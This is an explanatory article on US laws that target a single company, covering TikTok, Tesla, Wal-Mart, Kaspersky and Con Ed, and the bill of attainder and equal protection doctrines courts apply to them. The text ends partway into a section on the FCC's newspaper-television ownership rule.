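# What happens to laws written to fit a single technology company

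## What counts as a law written for one company?

The U.S. Senate's *No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2022), which Congress passed that December, ordered federal agencies to remove TikTok, and no other social network, from their phones and computers. It covers "the social networking service TikTok" and any successor from ByteDance, the Chinese company that then owned TikTok, or from a firm ByteDance owns. Congress had not changed the text by July 2026, but the ban no longer applied to the American version of TikTok because ByteDance had given up control of it, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on law.

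A single-company law is a statute that, when passed, applies in practice to only one company or corporate group. Legislatures usually write laws for classes instead, such as employers, banks or drivers. Governments have written single-company laws for firms in technology, telecommunications and finance, and the results are relevant to anyone drafting such a law today, including one for an AI developer.

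The definition has no sharp boundary, because every law picks out some class, as a tax code does when it taxes factories less than houses. *The Equal Protection Component of Legislative Generality*, by University of Toledo law professor Evan Zoldan, describes generality as a spectrum from a law for everybody to a law for one named person, with laws such as a tax on perhaps two publishers in between. Zoldan provisionally counts laws for groups of two to five as special, so his category is broader than "single-company law."

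### Four ways to write one

- A named law states the company's name in its text. The device ban is one.
- A described law names nobody but uses a description that only one company meets. Maryland's "Tesla Law", the opening example of Zoldan (2019), in *Legislative Design and the Controllable Costs of Special Legislation*, lets a carmaker sell directly to the public if it has no dealers in the state and deals only in electric or other non-fossil-fuel vehicles.
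- A threshold law applies above a size or quantity, such as revenue, employees or computing power. Maryland's Fair Share Health Care Fund Act of 2006 applied to employers with 10,000 or more workers in the state.
- A designation law sets criteria and leaves an official to list the companies covered. The 2024 federal law that forced the sale of TikTok's US business works partly in this way, since it lets the president add other apps under foreign control.

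A law can clearly be written for one company without naming it. Maryland's lawmakers and the reporters who covered them knew that only Tesla fitted the description in the exemption, and the legislature capped the number of licences at four in case a newcomer tried to use it too. The state's Fair Share act required large employers to spend at least 8% of payroll on health insurance or pay the state the difference. In the federal appeals court's opinion on the act, Judge Niemeyer traced it to a national campaign against Wal-Mart, which had 16,000 workers in Maryland, and described the spending rule as "crafted to cover just Wal-Mart".

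State courts have long looked beyond whether a law names its target. Zoldan cites an 1884 Kansas decision that a law can be special even if it only describes its target, and a 1981 Maryland decision noting that judges had upheld some laws that named their targets and struck down some that didn't. Courts often care more about whether others could later join the class a law covers. In 2005 Colorado's highest court called a class illusory if its drafters drew it so that nobody except the intended targets could ever join. A threshold of 10,000 workers raises fairly little concern under that test, because the law would cover any employer that grows past it. A law that only names a company covers a closed class. It can also be easy to escape, so drafters often add a successor clause, which extends the law to whoever takes over the named company or its product.

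A law can combine these methods. The 2024 law names ByteDance and TikTok and also lets the president designate others. For that reason, Zoldan (2024), in *Targeting TikTok*, doubts that Congress strictly "singled out" TikTok, since one could read the act as an early version of a general policy.

### Why legislatures do it

Speed is one reason to write a law for a single company. A law that names its target can be very short, because nobody has to define a class or argue about who else might fall into it. That makes it quick to pass once legislators want it, and easy to attach to a larger bill. The U.S. ban on TikTok on government devices shows both the speed and its limits. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *Entry into force with grace period of No TikTok on Government Devices*, starts in April 2021, and the bill then waited about twenty months. On 14 December 2022, a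 committee reported it and the full Senate passed it. It took effect on 29 December as part of a large spending act.

Legislators may also be responding to a known threat that existing law doesn't cover. *House Report 118-417*, on the U.S. House bill that became the 2024 TikTok law, notes that the United States has restricted foreign ownership of broadcasters for over a century, but finds no equivalent restriction on a foreign adversary having significant control over the company behind an app.

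Legislatures also single out a target because of scandal or anger, in reaction to something it has done or said. Congress cut off federal money to ACORN, a community-organising group rather than a business, amid fraud allegations that no court had tried. Florida's legislature voted to dissolve the special district through which Disney governed the land around its theme park, after the company criticised a state law on what schools may teach about sexuality and gender. A sponsor said, in a remark that Zoldan quotes, that "this bill does target one company".

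A company's rivals may also want a law to be narrow. Established carmakers accepted Maryland's exemption for Tesla only on the understanding that no other manufacturer would get it.

Many of these laws are favours, as in the Tesla case. New Jersey and Washington passed Tesla laws of their own. In 2015 Congress passed a bill that deemed TransCanada's application for the Keystone XL oil pipeline to satisfy every federal review requirement, but President Obama vetoed it. Zoldan explains such favours with a standard argument from the economics of politics. A single company that wants a privilege has a simple request and no allies to coordinate, while the harm is spread thinly across a public with little reason to organise. By the same logic, laws that burden one company should be rare, because the target has the most to lose and will fight hardest. They pass when a campaign, a security scare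 or a political quarrel is strong enough to overcome that resistance.

### The argument over general laws

Suspicion of laws written for one party is old. John Locke denied that a legislature may rule by "extemporary arbitrary decrees", and the English jurist William Blackstone thought an order about a single person was a judicial sentence, not a law. Zoldan draws on that tradition to argue that the US Constitution contains a value of legislative generality, a preference for laws that apply to people by class rather than by identity. The Supreme Court has not accepted this, so for now generality is mostly an argument about good lawmaking. In *Bank Markazi v. Peterson* (2016), the justices upheld a statute that decided one pending case against Iran's central bank, and Zoldan (2016), in *Bank Markazi and the Undervaluation of Legislative Generality*, reads the decision as a refusal to recognise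 any principle of generality.

The main concern with such laws is equal treatment. In 2005 Congress passed a law that let the parents of Terri Schiavo, a Florida woman on life support, take to federal court a dispute that state courts had already settled. Supporters and opponents both acknowledged that thousands of families faced similar situations, but the law did nothing for them. Maryland's Wal-Mart act raised the same problem with a burden instead of a benefit, since an employer with 9,000 workers and no health plan would have owed nothing.

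Requiring laws to be general also limits favouritism and revenge. A legislator who can help one person by statute can sell that help. In the Abscam operation, FBI agents posed as representatives of rich sheikhs and offered members of Congress money for private immigration bills. The investigation led to the indictment of 25 people, including a senator and six representatives. Legislatures took revenge during the American Revolution, when they confiscated the property of suspected loyalists by name and banished some of them. *Due Process and the Right to an Individualized Hearing* (Zoldan, 2023) explains that an agency acting against a few identified parties generally owes them notice and a hearing. A legislature can pass a law against a company without either, so the company may have less protection from a hostile statute than from a hostile regulator.

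Part of the historical case against special laws no longer applies. Between 1905 and 1907 Congress enacted more than 6,000 private bills and fewer than 700 public ones, and critics complained that lawmakers had no time left for general questions. One statute about TikTok does not cause that problem. A related objection remains relevant, because well-connected people who can get a law of their own have little reason to press for a better general one. In the nineteenth century state legislatures granted corporate charters one at a time, and Zoldan reports that they passed effective general incorporation laws only after state constitutions banned special charters.

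One defence of specific laws is that some problems have a single source. When the Great Salt Lake threatened to flood the land around it, a causeway owned by the Southern Pacific railway was part of the cause. The railway agreed to breach it, and Utah passed a law protecting the company from claims over the mining operations that the water would destroy. A law about causeway owners in general would have been vaguer but still covered only that company. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 1977, when it called Richard Nixon a "legitimate class of one" and upheld a law that put his presidential papers in government custody.

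A targeted law can make the law more uniform. It may remove a privilege that nobody else has, or settle the first case of its kind and set the rule for later ones. In 1790 Congress granted a pension to a named widow and orphan of the Revolutionary War and, in the same statute, to the widows and orphans of other soldiers killed in service. Zoldan makes this defence at length, and it carries some weight because he is the main advocate of the principle that laws should be general.

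The disagreement is mostly about whether the company differs from its peers in a way that is relevant to the law's purpose. ByteDance's ownership is a relevant difference if the worry is Chinese access to data. Other apps have Chinese owners too, so the strongest answer to a charge of unfairness is that the president can bring them under the law. Wal-Mart's size was a much weaker reason for a rule about health insurance.

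For borderline cases, Zoldan would change legislative procedure instead of asking judges to draw the line. He suggests that legislatures require a supermajority, public notice with a chance to comment, or an official statement of purpose before they pass a special law. Delaware already requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber for some special laws. Congress has rules for private bills, which name a beneficiary in the title, but it passes most laws like the TikTok and Tesla ones as ordinary public laws, so those rules don't apply to them.

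### The legal terms

US law has no single rule against laws written for one company, but several partial rules recur in nearly every dispute. The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish an identified person or group without a trial. Equal protection, also a constitutional rule, requires the government to justify treating similar parties differently. Courts usually enforce it through rational basis review, which upholds a law if any legitimate reason could support it. They reserve heightened scrutiny, a family of stricter tests, for cases such as laws that burden speech. Many state constitutions restrict special legislation, meaning laws for one party or a closed group. Under preemption, federal law displaces conflicting state law, regardless of whom the state law targets.

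### What can become of such a law

- Struck down: a court refuses to let the government enforce it. JURIST's *Maryland Wal-Mart health care law ruling [4th Circuit]* (2007) records that outcome for the Fair Share act. The ground was preemption by the federal statute on employee benefits.
- Upheld: a court hears the challenge and lets the law stand. The Supreme Court did this for the 2024 TikTok law on 17 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok* recounts.
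- Repealed: the legislature removes the law, or lets it lapse under a sunset clause, wording that ends a provision on a set date or event. Telecommunications has a near relative in forbearance, the US regulator's power to stop applying a statutory rule that it finds unnecessary.
- Widened into a general rule: a legislature or regulator extends the duty to the company's competitors.
- Avoided: the company changes its structure, product or location until the words no longer fit. Divestiture, the sale or separation of a business by its owner, is one way, and some laws demand it.
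- Overtaken by events: the company shrinks or merges, or the market moves on, while the text stays as it was.

One law can meet several of these fates. Three days after the Supreme Court upheld the 2024 act, President Trump ordered the Attorney General not to enforce it, and a year later ByteDance completed a divestiture. A court ruling upholding a law is therefore little evidence that anyone applied it. Widening a law also doesn't always make it general. The federal procurement rule *4.2202 Prohibition* extends the TikTok device ban to equipment that government contractors use, so the ban covers more devices but still targets one company.

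No dataset of single-company laws seems to exist, though a longer search might turn one up, so it is unknown how often each outcome occurs. Zoldan notes that scholars rarely study special legislation as a category. Digital Policy Alert files the device ban under public procurement and blacklisting, which would not distinguish it from a ban on a whole class of products. Laws that identify a company by description or threshold are even harder to count, because someone has to work out which companies they fit. *Legislating Stock Prices*, a study by Cohen, Diether and Malloy of how legislation moves share prices, found that it was often difficult to tell which firms a given law would affect.

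The cases in the following sections are well-known examples rather than a systematic sample. They lean towards laws that people fought over in court or in the newspapers, because a clause that helps one firm without competitors noticing leaves much less of a public record.

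## Do US courts strike such laws down as punishment without trial?

US courts almost never strike down such laws as punishment without trial. In 2002 the electricity company Consolidated Edison persuaded a federal appeals court that a New York law against it was a bill of attainder, meaning a law that punishes without trial. The judges could find no earlier case in which a corporation had won on that ground. Telephone companies, the owner of the *Exxon Valdez*, a Russian antivirus firm, Huawei and TikTok have all made the same argument and lost in the end.

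### The clause and its two elements

The Constitution bars both Congress and the states from passing bills of attainder. In England, the term meant an act of Parliament that sentenced a named person to death without a trial. The sentence usually brought "corruption of blood", which stopped the person's heirs from inheriting. Parliament also passed bills of pains and penalties, which imposed banishment, prison or the loss of property instead. The US Supreme Court has treated these as bills of attainder since the 1860s.

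A law violates the clause only if it has two elements, specificity and punishment. Specificity means that the law picks out its target. In 1946 the Supreme Court held that a law can do this by naming people or by covering "easily ascertainable members of a group", so a legislature can't avoid the clause just by leaving out a name. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, has decided many of the modern cases about companies. In its *BellSouth Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (1998), Judge Williams doubted that specificity "retains any real bite", since virtually every law works by describing a class.

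A law that describes a company instead of naming it therefore gets little extra protection from this kind of challenge. Governments sometimes concede at the outset that a law singles out a company, and the dispute is then over whether the law punishes it.

### How courts recognise a punishment

The Supreme Court set out its approach in *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977). Nixon argued that the law on his presidential papers punished him by name. The Court upheld the law, calling him "a legitimate class of one" because only his materials needed immediate attention. It also gave weight to the commission that the same law set up to study how to preserve later presidents' records. A law that singles out one person violates the Bill of Attainder Clause only if it also punishes that person, and the Court used three tests for punishment.

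- The historical test asks whether legislatures traditionally used this kind of burden as a punishment. The list includes death, prison, banishment, punitive confiscation of property and bans on working in an occupation.
- The functional test asks whether the burden, given its type and severity, reasonably serves some purpose other than punishment.
- The motivational test asks whether the legislative record shows an intent to punish.

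The functional test usually decides the case. In the D.C. Circuit's *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018), Judge Tatel described the test as identifying the law's purpose, determining its burden and comparing the two. A burden somewhat greater than necessary can pass, because judges are looking for one so disproportionate that the stated purpose looks like a cover.

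A law is more likely to survive if it safeguards the target's legal rights, has an end date, lets the target lift the burden by taking some action, or sets conditions instead of a flat ban. It is less likely to survive if it burdens only one of several parties in the same position. The test is harder to pass than rational basis review because the government must rely on a purpose Congress actually had, not one a lawyer thought of later. But Congress doesn't have to choose the narrowest law that would work.

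The motivational test is rarely decisive by itself. Courts require unmistakable evidence that the legislature intended to punish, and a few angry remarks by individual members aren't enough.

Courts apply the historical test less strictly than it sounds. The Supreme Court's four main decisions striking down laws under the clause all concerned people whom a legislature had shut out of some kind of work: Confederate sympathisers after the Civil War, and Communists or alleged subversives in 1946 and 1965. Yet in 1898 the Court upheld a New York law that stopped convicted felons from practising medicine, because its aim was to protect patients. In *SBC Communications, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1998), the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas, drew a general rule from these cases. A law with a legitimate, nonpunitive function, purpose and structure isn't punishment,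 even if it bars named people from a profession. On that reading, an occupational ban counts as punishment under the historical test only if the functional test also supports that result.

### The Bell companies

The *SBC* case was about the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which names twenty companies. The list grew out of an antitrust suit the Justice Department filed in 1974, which accused AT&T of using its local telephone monopolies to dominate long distance service and equipment. AT&T settled in 1982 and gave up the local companies, known as the Bell operating companies, which were then grouped into seven regional firms.

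The settlement kept the Bell companies out of long distance, equipment and information services. A company that controlled the local lines could give its own services better access to those lines, or subsidise those services with its monopoly income. A judge supervised these limits for over a decade and lifted the one on information services in 1991. Congress replaced the settlement with the 1996 act.

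Most of the act's rules on local competition apply to every established local telephone company. A separate group of "Special Provisions" applies only to the twenty, from the Bell Telephone Company of Nevada to the Wisconsin Telephone Company, and to any successor that provides local service by wire. These provisions restricted four lines of business:

- Long distance: a Bell company needed permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecom regulator, before selling long distance service to customers in its home region. To get it, the company had to show that its local market was open to competition.
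- Equipment: it could not make or sell telecommunications equipment until it had that permission.
- Electronic publishing, such as news services and databases: it could offer this over its own network only through a separate affiliate or a joint venture, until February 2000.
- Alarm monitoring: every Bell company except Ameritech's had to stay out for five years.

In return, the companies could immediately sell long distance service outside their home regions, which the settlement had not allowed.

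SBC, one of the regional firms, applied in April 1997 to offer long distance service in Oklahoma. The FCC refused in June, and in July SBC sued in a federal court in Texas. It argued that Congress was punishing the Bell companies for their former parent's antitrust violations. On 31 December 1997 Judge Joe Kendall agreed and declared the provisions void. *Texas Judge Rips Telecom Act Finds Prejudice Against Baby Bells*, in the trade magazine Fortnightly, reported that some observers saw a clear victory for the companies, while others thought the ruling upset a delicate compromise among many interests.

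Less than a year later, the Fifth Circuit reversed Kendall. It called the arguments on SBC's side "beguiling" but found that the provisions were not punishment, because they served fair competition, their restrictions were not permanent, and nothing in the record showed that Congress meant to punish anyone.

The D.C. Circuit had already reached a similar conclusion in May 1998, when BellSouth challenged the limits on electronic publishing. Judge Williams compared the limits with the law that then kept commercial banks out of investment banking, which nobody had challenged as a bill of attainder. BellSouth could also enter publishing at any time by setting up a separate affiliate. Judge Sentelle dissented, arguing that Congress's use of names should count as evidence of punishment, but the majority found no support for that view in earlier cases.

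BellSouth sued again, this time over long distance, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against it later in 1998. The court reasoned that a restriction is not legislative punishment in the historical sense if the company can always lift it by meeting its conditions. BellSouth asked the Supreme Court to review the publishing decision, and the Department of Justice opposed the request in its *Brief for the United States and the Federal Communications Commission in Opposition*. The D.C. Circuit was still relying on both BellSouth rulings in 2024.

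### A tanker, an antivirus company and Huawei

The Bell companies' cases were fairly easy because the companies had ways out of their restrictions. Kaspersky's was harder. In 2017 US officials worried that Russia could get into federal systems through the Moscow company's antivirus software, which needs deep access to the computers it protects. At a Senate hearing, six heads of intelligence agencies told Marco Rubio that they would not install it on their own computers. In September the Department of Homeland Security ordered most agencies to begin removing it. In December a defence act banned all federal use of hardware, software or services from Kaspersky, its successors and companies under common control with it. The ban had no end date and set no conditions under which Kaspersky could return.

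The D.C. Circuit dismissed the challenge anyway. Kaspersky suggested several milder laws that Congress could have passed: one with a sunset clause, one that let the company back in if it stopped operating in Russia, and one that exempted services. The court found that each would either protect federal computers less well or barely help the company. Kaspersky also proposed debarment, the ordinary procedure for excluding a government contractor. Debarment blocks new contracts but would not have removed software already installed on agencies' machines.

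Kaspersky had a stronger argument that other cybersecurity firms also do business in Russia. The court answered that experts had warned Congress about Kaspersky but not about those firms, and that Congress may deal with the most urgent threat first. As in Nixon's case, the statute also went beyond its immediate target, by ordering the Defense Department to review how agencies remove other suspect products.

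The ruling relies heavily on the government's role as a buyer. Kaspersky could still sell to everyone else, and Judge Tatel described the ban as "a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere". In February 2020 a federal judge in Texas followed the same reasoning in *Huawei v. United States*, which concerned a 2018 law that stopped federal agencies from buying the Chinese company's equipment and from contracting with firms that relied on it.

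The *Exxon Valdez* case concerned a shipping ban, not government purchasing. The tanker ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, on 24 March 1989. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 barred from the sound any tanker that had spilled more than a million gallons of oil at sea after 22 March 1989. The act named no ship, but the date made its target plain. In *SeaRiver v. Mineta* (2002), the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that the ban was not punishment and upheld it. The owner could still use the tanker elsewhere.

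### The company that won

Consolidated Edison (Con Ed) supplies New York City with electricity. In 2000 it also ran Indian Point 2, a nuclear plant in Westchester County. The plant used four steam generators that Con Ed had bought from Westinghouse in 1972. By the late 1970s Westinghouse knew that tubes in this model could corrode and fail, and by 1997 seven of the eight plants using it had replaced their generators. Con Ed bought replacements in 1985 but had not installed them.

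On 15 February 2000 a tube cracked, and radioactive steam leaked into the surrounding water. Investigators detected no raised radiation outside the plant. Con Ed shut the plant down, replaced the generators and restarted it by January 2001, buying electricity elsewhere in the meantime. An agreement with the state's utility regulator, the Public Service Commission, let Con Ed pass such costs on to customers through a temporary rate increase. The commission could later make Con Ed refund any costs it had incurred imprudently, and commission staff began looking into the outage.

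The legislature didn't wait for them. According to the Northern District of New York's *Consolidated Edison Co. of New York, Inc. v. Pataki* (2000), lawmakers drafted a bill after the commission decided not to suspend the rate adjustment immediately. Both houses passed it a week after its introduction on 20 March, and Governor Pataki signed it in August as Chapter 190 of that year's laws. Chapter 190 declared that Con Ed had "failed to exercise reasonable care" and ordered the commission to stop the company from charging customers for any of the cost of replacement power. Con Ed also had to refund what it had already collected. The commission put the sum at about $250 million.

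Con Ed sued within a week. The district court blocked the law in October 2000, and the Second Circuit upheld that result in June 2002, solely on the attainder ground, in *Consolidated Edison Company of New York, Inc. v. George E. Pataki* (2002).

The appeals court first found that Chapter 190 determined guilt. The law dealt with one past event, blamed one company for it and imposed a penalty that no earlier rule had set. The legislature also bypassed an established procedure under which the commission was already deciding the same question.

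The court then asked whether the burden was punishment. Some of the $250 million covered costs that Con Ed faced only because the outage was an accident, such as overtime pay or power bought when prices were high. The judges did not object to making the company pay those. Customers had done nothing wrong, and making a utility pay for its own carelessness gives it a reason to be more careful.

But if Con Ed had replaced the generators on schedule, it would still have had to shut the plant, buy electricity and pay workers. The costs would have been much the same, and the commission would have let it charge customers for them. Making Con Ed absorb those costs did not compensate customers, who would have paid them anyway. Nor could it encourage utilities to act sooner, since they would face the same costs if they did. The court could find no purpose for that part of the law except punishment.

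New York also couldn't defend the law as a safety measure, because federal law leaves nuclear safety to federal regulators. During the state senate debate, Senator Velella, one of the bill's sponsors, had told colleagues, "Velella's law is going to stop them and punish them." The court wouldn't have struck down the law for a few such remarks alone, but it treated them as support for what it had already concluded. Because Chapter 190 was a single provision, the judges refused to remove only the unconstitutional part and struck down the whole law.

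Con Ed won where the Bell companies and Kaspersky lost because Chapter 190 assigned blame for something that had already happened, then charged the company for costs that had little to do with the blame. The Bell provisions and the Kaspersky ban dealt with what a company might do next, and Congress could point to a risk that each burden reduced. The size of the burden doesn't explain the different outcomes. Being kept out of long distance service was serious for a telephone company, and Kaspersky, like Con Ed, had no way to lift its burden.

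The defeat was also avoidable. The court said the legislature could have limited the ban to the extra costs of an unplanned outage, and that a legislature has much more freedom to change future utility rates, even for a single utility.

### Does the clause protect companies at all?

The same decision held that corporations can invoke the clause. The Second Circuit appears to be the only federal appeals court that has decided the point. The D.C. Circuit and the Fifth Circuit have assumed for the sake of argument that they can, and ruled against the company for other reasons. The Supreme Court has only hinted at an answer, in a 1995 footnote about laws that burden "a single individual or firm".

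The Second Circuit reasoned that the Bill of Attainder Clause protects corporations because it guarantees a fair procedure before punishment, much like the due process rights corporations already have. The court also reasoned that when a legislature takes a company's money, it takes it from the shareholders too, and they would lose their protection if the company couldn't sue. It mentioned old English statutes that had penalized boroughs, which showed that attainders had not always been limited to people.

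Critics are not convinced that the Bill of Attainder Clause should protect corporations. Terence Check, in *Are TikTok “Bans” a Bill of Attainder?*, calls this extension "particularly ahistorical", since no one can behead a company. Check, a lawyer at the federal cybersecurity agency writing in a personal capacity, also warns that a broad reading of the clause could stop Congress from responding quickly to foreign threats. The Justice Department made a similar threshold argument against TikTok in 2024, but the D.C. Circuit declined to decide it.

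The middle position, that a company can use the clause but suffers less from a given burden than a person would, has had more practical effect. Kaspersky complained that Congress had branded it disloyal, as laws of the 1860s and 1940s had branded people. The D.C. Circuit replied that a company's reputation is a financial asset, while the same label can damage a person's ties to neighbours, family and, usually, their only country. In 2003 the same court had struck down a law that restricted one father's visits to his daughter and in effect declared him a child abuser. A company would struggle to show an injury of that kind. The open question of whether the clause protects companies at all has made little difference so far, because most would have lost anyway. It would matter a great deal to a company outside the Second Circuit that faced a law like New York's.

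### The TikTok law

The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which President Biden signed on 24 April 2024, is a harder case than any of the federal laws above. It bans others from supporting a "foreign adversary controlled application", a term it defines in two ways.

The first part covers any website or app that ByteDance or TikTok operates, directly or indirectly. It also covers those operated by their subsidiaries, by successors under a foreign adversary's control, and by entities that they own or control. It applies without any finding about these companies.

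The second is general. It covers any other company with user accounts, shared content and more than a million monthly users if a foreign adversary controls the company and the president decides that it is a significant threat to national security. The adversaries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company can count as controlled if it has its headquarters in one of those countries, or if people or firms based there hold at least 20% of it. Before deciding, the president must issue a public notice and, at least 30 days ahead, send Congress a public report. Sites mainly for product, business or travel reviews are exempt.

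The ban applies to app stores and internet hosting companies, which face fines if they distribute, maintain or update a covered app in the United States. It took effect for TikTok on 19 January 2025, 270 days after the act passed. A "qualified divestiture" lifts the ban at any time. This requires the president to find that a foreign adversary no longer controls the app, and the US business to have no continuing operational relationship with its former owner, including cooperation on the algorithm that recommends videos.

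TikTok and ByteDance challenged the act directly in the appeals court, as the act required. In *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024), the D.C. Circuit rejected their claims, including those based on speech and equal protection. Judge Ginsburg agreed that the act was specific but held that it was not punishment. TikTok argued that the act confiscated its property and shut it out of its business. The court answered that the act required "a sale, not a confiscation", and resembled the limits on the Bell companies' lines of business. Because TikTok could return to the market at any time by divesting, the second BellSouth ruling nearly settled the historical test for punishment.

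The court dealt with the functional test in one paragraph. It had already found that the act passed strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard of constitutional review, and it saw the act as a forward-looking response to a security risk. Ginsburg wrote that the motivational test "hardly merits discussion".

Matthew Steilen (2024), in *Brief Amicus Curiae of Professor Matthew Steilen in Support of Petitioners*, had urged the court to reach the opposite result. Steilen, a legal historian at the University at Buffalo, compares the act with the attainders that Americans passed during the Revolution. A 1778 Virginia bill drafted by Thomas Jefferson gave Josiah Philips, who led an armed gang of loyalists, one month to surrender for trial. Otherwise he would stand convicted of treason and face death. Pennsylvania attainted several named people unless they gave themselves up, and seized their property.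 Its law also let the state's executive council add more names, and it eventually reached about 500 people. New York's Confiscation Act of 1779 gave the loyalists it named no chance to surrender for trial.

In Steilen's account, legislatures nearly always justified attainders as a response to a security threat. Many attainders were conditional, so a law can be one even if it gives its target a way to avoid the penalty. Some let the executive add targets, much as the TikTok act lets the president do.

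The point about security is the most damaging to the D.C. Circuit's reasoning. If the aim of preventing harm were enough to make a law nonpunitive, Virginia's act would pass too, and the Supreme Court recognised in 1965 that punishment can be preventive. The D.C. Circuit's opinion doesn't engage with this history. But the functional test requires more than a stated aim. The court concluded that only divestiture would work after examining the evidence and the alternatives at length, including TikTok's proposal to store American users' data with the US company Oracle. Virginia's act would do badly on such a review, because officers caught Philips by ordinary methods before the state had published it. The court therefore has the stronger argument here, although its opinion would be better if it had explained why.

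Steilen's argument is stronger when it comes to the option to sell. The court's answer fits the TikTok app, which can continue under a new owner, better than it fits ByteDance. The Bell companies could enter publishing through an affiliate with the same parent, but ByteDance can't keep control of TikTok's American business in any form. Steilen argues that being forced to sell, probably at a large discount, is itself the kind of penalty that revolutionary legislatures imposed. Kaspersky's case is a weak precedent here too, because that law didn't restrict sales to private customers.

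The best reply comes from outside the attainder ruling, in Chief Judge Srinivasan's separate opinion on the speech claim, which relied on the century-old limits on foreign ownership of broadcasters. Those limits also make ownership depend on nationality, and courts have not treated them as punishment. The comparison makes the TikTok act look more like a familiar restriction on owners, though the broadcast limits were written for everyone, not one company.

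The president's power to add companies can be read as evidence for or against punishment. It reminds Steilen of Pennsylvania's growing list. In the Nixon and Kaspersky cases, however, judges took a provision that looked beyond the immediate target as a sign that the legislature was trying to solve a problem rather than punish someone. The TikTok act's general provision fits that description fairly well, because it sets criteria and requires a public report.

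The evidence that Congress meant to punish TikTok is weak by the standard of earlier cases. Steilen quotes members who were angry that TikTok had prompted its users to phone their offices, and others who accused the company of lying to them. In one of the earlier cases, New York's senators had openly called for punishment, and their statements would not have been enough without the excess burden.

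The Supreme Court didn't take up the bill of attainder claim. The Congressional Research Service's *TikTok v. Garland* (2024) notes that when the Court agreed to hear TikTok's appeal, it asked for briefs on the First Amendment challenge. The D.C. Circuit's few pages on attainder therefore remain the main ruling on whether a law that forces a named company to sell its business is a bill of attainder.

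## Do equal treatment and free speech rules protect a company that is singled out?

An equal protection claim alone rarely helps a company that a law singles out. Courts look more closely if the law burdens speech, which is how Rupert Murdoch's newspaper company won its challenge to an act of Congress in 1988. TikTok made similar arguments in 2024 and 2025 and lost, because judges found that its differences from other platforms justified the law.

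### American Express and the pushcarts

When many Chicago banks closed in the early 1930s, small businesses called currency exchanges took over part of their work, cashing cheques for a fee and selling money orders. Many had too little capital to be safe. In 1943 Illinois began to license them. To get a licence, an exchange had to post a bond, buy insurance and convince a state official that it would benefit its neighbourhood. It also had to keep at least $3,000 in cash and accept yearly inspections, and it could not share a room with another business.

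The Illinois act exempted money orders issued by the Post Office, two telegraph companies and American Express. American Express sold its orders in drugstores and grocery shops without a licence. A small partnership that sold "Bondified" money orders wanted to do the same and sued over the American Express exemption.

In *Morey v. Doud* (1957), the Supreme Court ruled for the partnership. Justice Burton accepted that a law may treat companies differently, even by name, if they really do differ. But this exemption depended on American Express's name, not on its large size or solvency, and Burton objected that the state had created "a closed class". American Express money orders would stay unregulated even if the company got into financial trouble, while a competitor that became just as sound would still need a licence. The exemption also took no account of the shops that sold the orders, although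 customers relied partly on them.

Justice Black dissented because he thought judges should be lenient about business regulation and save their close attention for laws that touch freedoms such as speech and religion. Justice Frankfurter, joined by Justice Harlan, argued that Illinois could legislate for the facts in front of it, and that courts could strike down the exemption later if American Express lost its good standing.

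The dissenters' view prevailed in 1976. New Orleans had banned food pushcarts from the French Quarter, its main tourist district, but exempted vendors who had worked there continuously for at least eight years before January 1972. Two vendors qualified. Princeton University's *New Orleans v. Dukes* recounts that Nancy Dukes, who had run a pushcart there for only two years, sued. A federal appeals court ruled for her, relying mainly on *Morey*.

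The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *New Orleans v. Dukes* (1976). The city could reasonably believe that street vendors spoiled the district's charm, and it could begin by removing the newer ones. The justices also overruled *Morey*, which was the only decision since 1937 in which the Court had struck down a state economic regulation on equal protection grounds, according to an encyclopedia entry on *Dukes*.

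The New Orleans exemption was as closed as the one in Illinois, because a hot dog seller who had not started by 1963 could never qualify. After *Dukes*, a closed class alone does not make a business regulation fail the federal test, although it can still be a problem under state constitutions.

Courts now apply rational basis review when a company challenges an ordinary business law on equal protection grounds, so the government can win with a reason its lawyers thought of after the law passed. The most natural complaint, that the law ignores a competitor that does the same thing, is weak because a legislature may deal with a problem one step at a time.

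That leniency also applies to laws that favour one company. A rival carmaker would probably lose a federal equal protection challenge to Maryland's exemption for Tesla, because the state could say that it wanted to encourage electric cars, whether or not that was its real reason. Maryland could have defended its health spending rule for Wal-Mart in the same way, by calling it a first step that began with the largest employers.

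### When Congress decides a pending case

A company might instead object that the legislature has taken over the work of a court. Iran's central bank, Bank Markazi, made that argument in 2016. Its opponents, according to Willamette Law Online's *Bank Markazi v. Peterson* (2016), were sixteen groups of victims of Iran-sponsored terrorism, more than 1,000 people in all, who wanted to collect court judgments from assets that a New York bank held for Bank Markazi.

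Congress passed a law in 2012 to help them. The statute removed the immunity that normally protects a foreign state's property and overrode New York rules that stood in the way. It covered only one case, identified by docket number (Blackman, 2016, *The Chief Justice on the Separation of Powers and Judicial Independence*). The Supreme Court upheld the statute six to two.

Justice Ginsburg's majority opinion treated the statute as a change in the law for courts to apply, rather than a decision in the case. She noted that it affected sixteen sets of claims, and held that a law isn't suspect just because it applies to a few parties. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2016) notes that the opinion also relied on the statute's connection to foreign affairs, where Congress and the president have the leading role.

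Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justice Sotomayor, replied that the Constitution gives only judges the power to decide cases. He thought the ruling left Congress free to "pick the winners and losers in particular pending cases".

In *Bank Markazi and the Undervaluation of Legislative Generality*, Zoldan observes that Roberts, in dissent, objected to Congress intruding on the courts but not to a law written for one party. Zoldan thinks the main problem is the singling out itself, whether or not a lawsuit is pending, and that the majority and the dissent therefore both missed it.

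It's unclear how much of the ruling would carry over to an ordinary private company. Ginsburg relied on the long history of presidents and Congress controlling the property of foreign states, so a domestic company could argue that its own lawsuit is different. But it could not rely simply on being the law's only target, because the majority rejected that argument without limiting its answer to foreign affairs.

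### Eighteen words about Rupert Murdoch

The analysis changes when a law affects speech. Since 1975 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had generally refused to let anyone own both a daily newspaper and a television station in the same community, so that local news would have several owners. The agency could grant temporary waivers, usually to give an owner time to sell one of the two.

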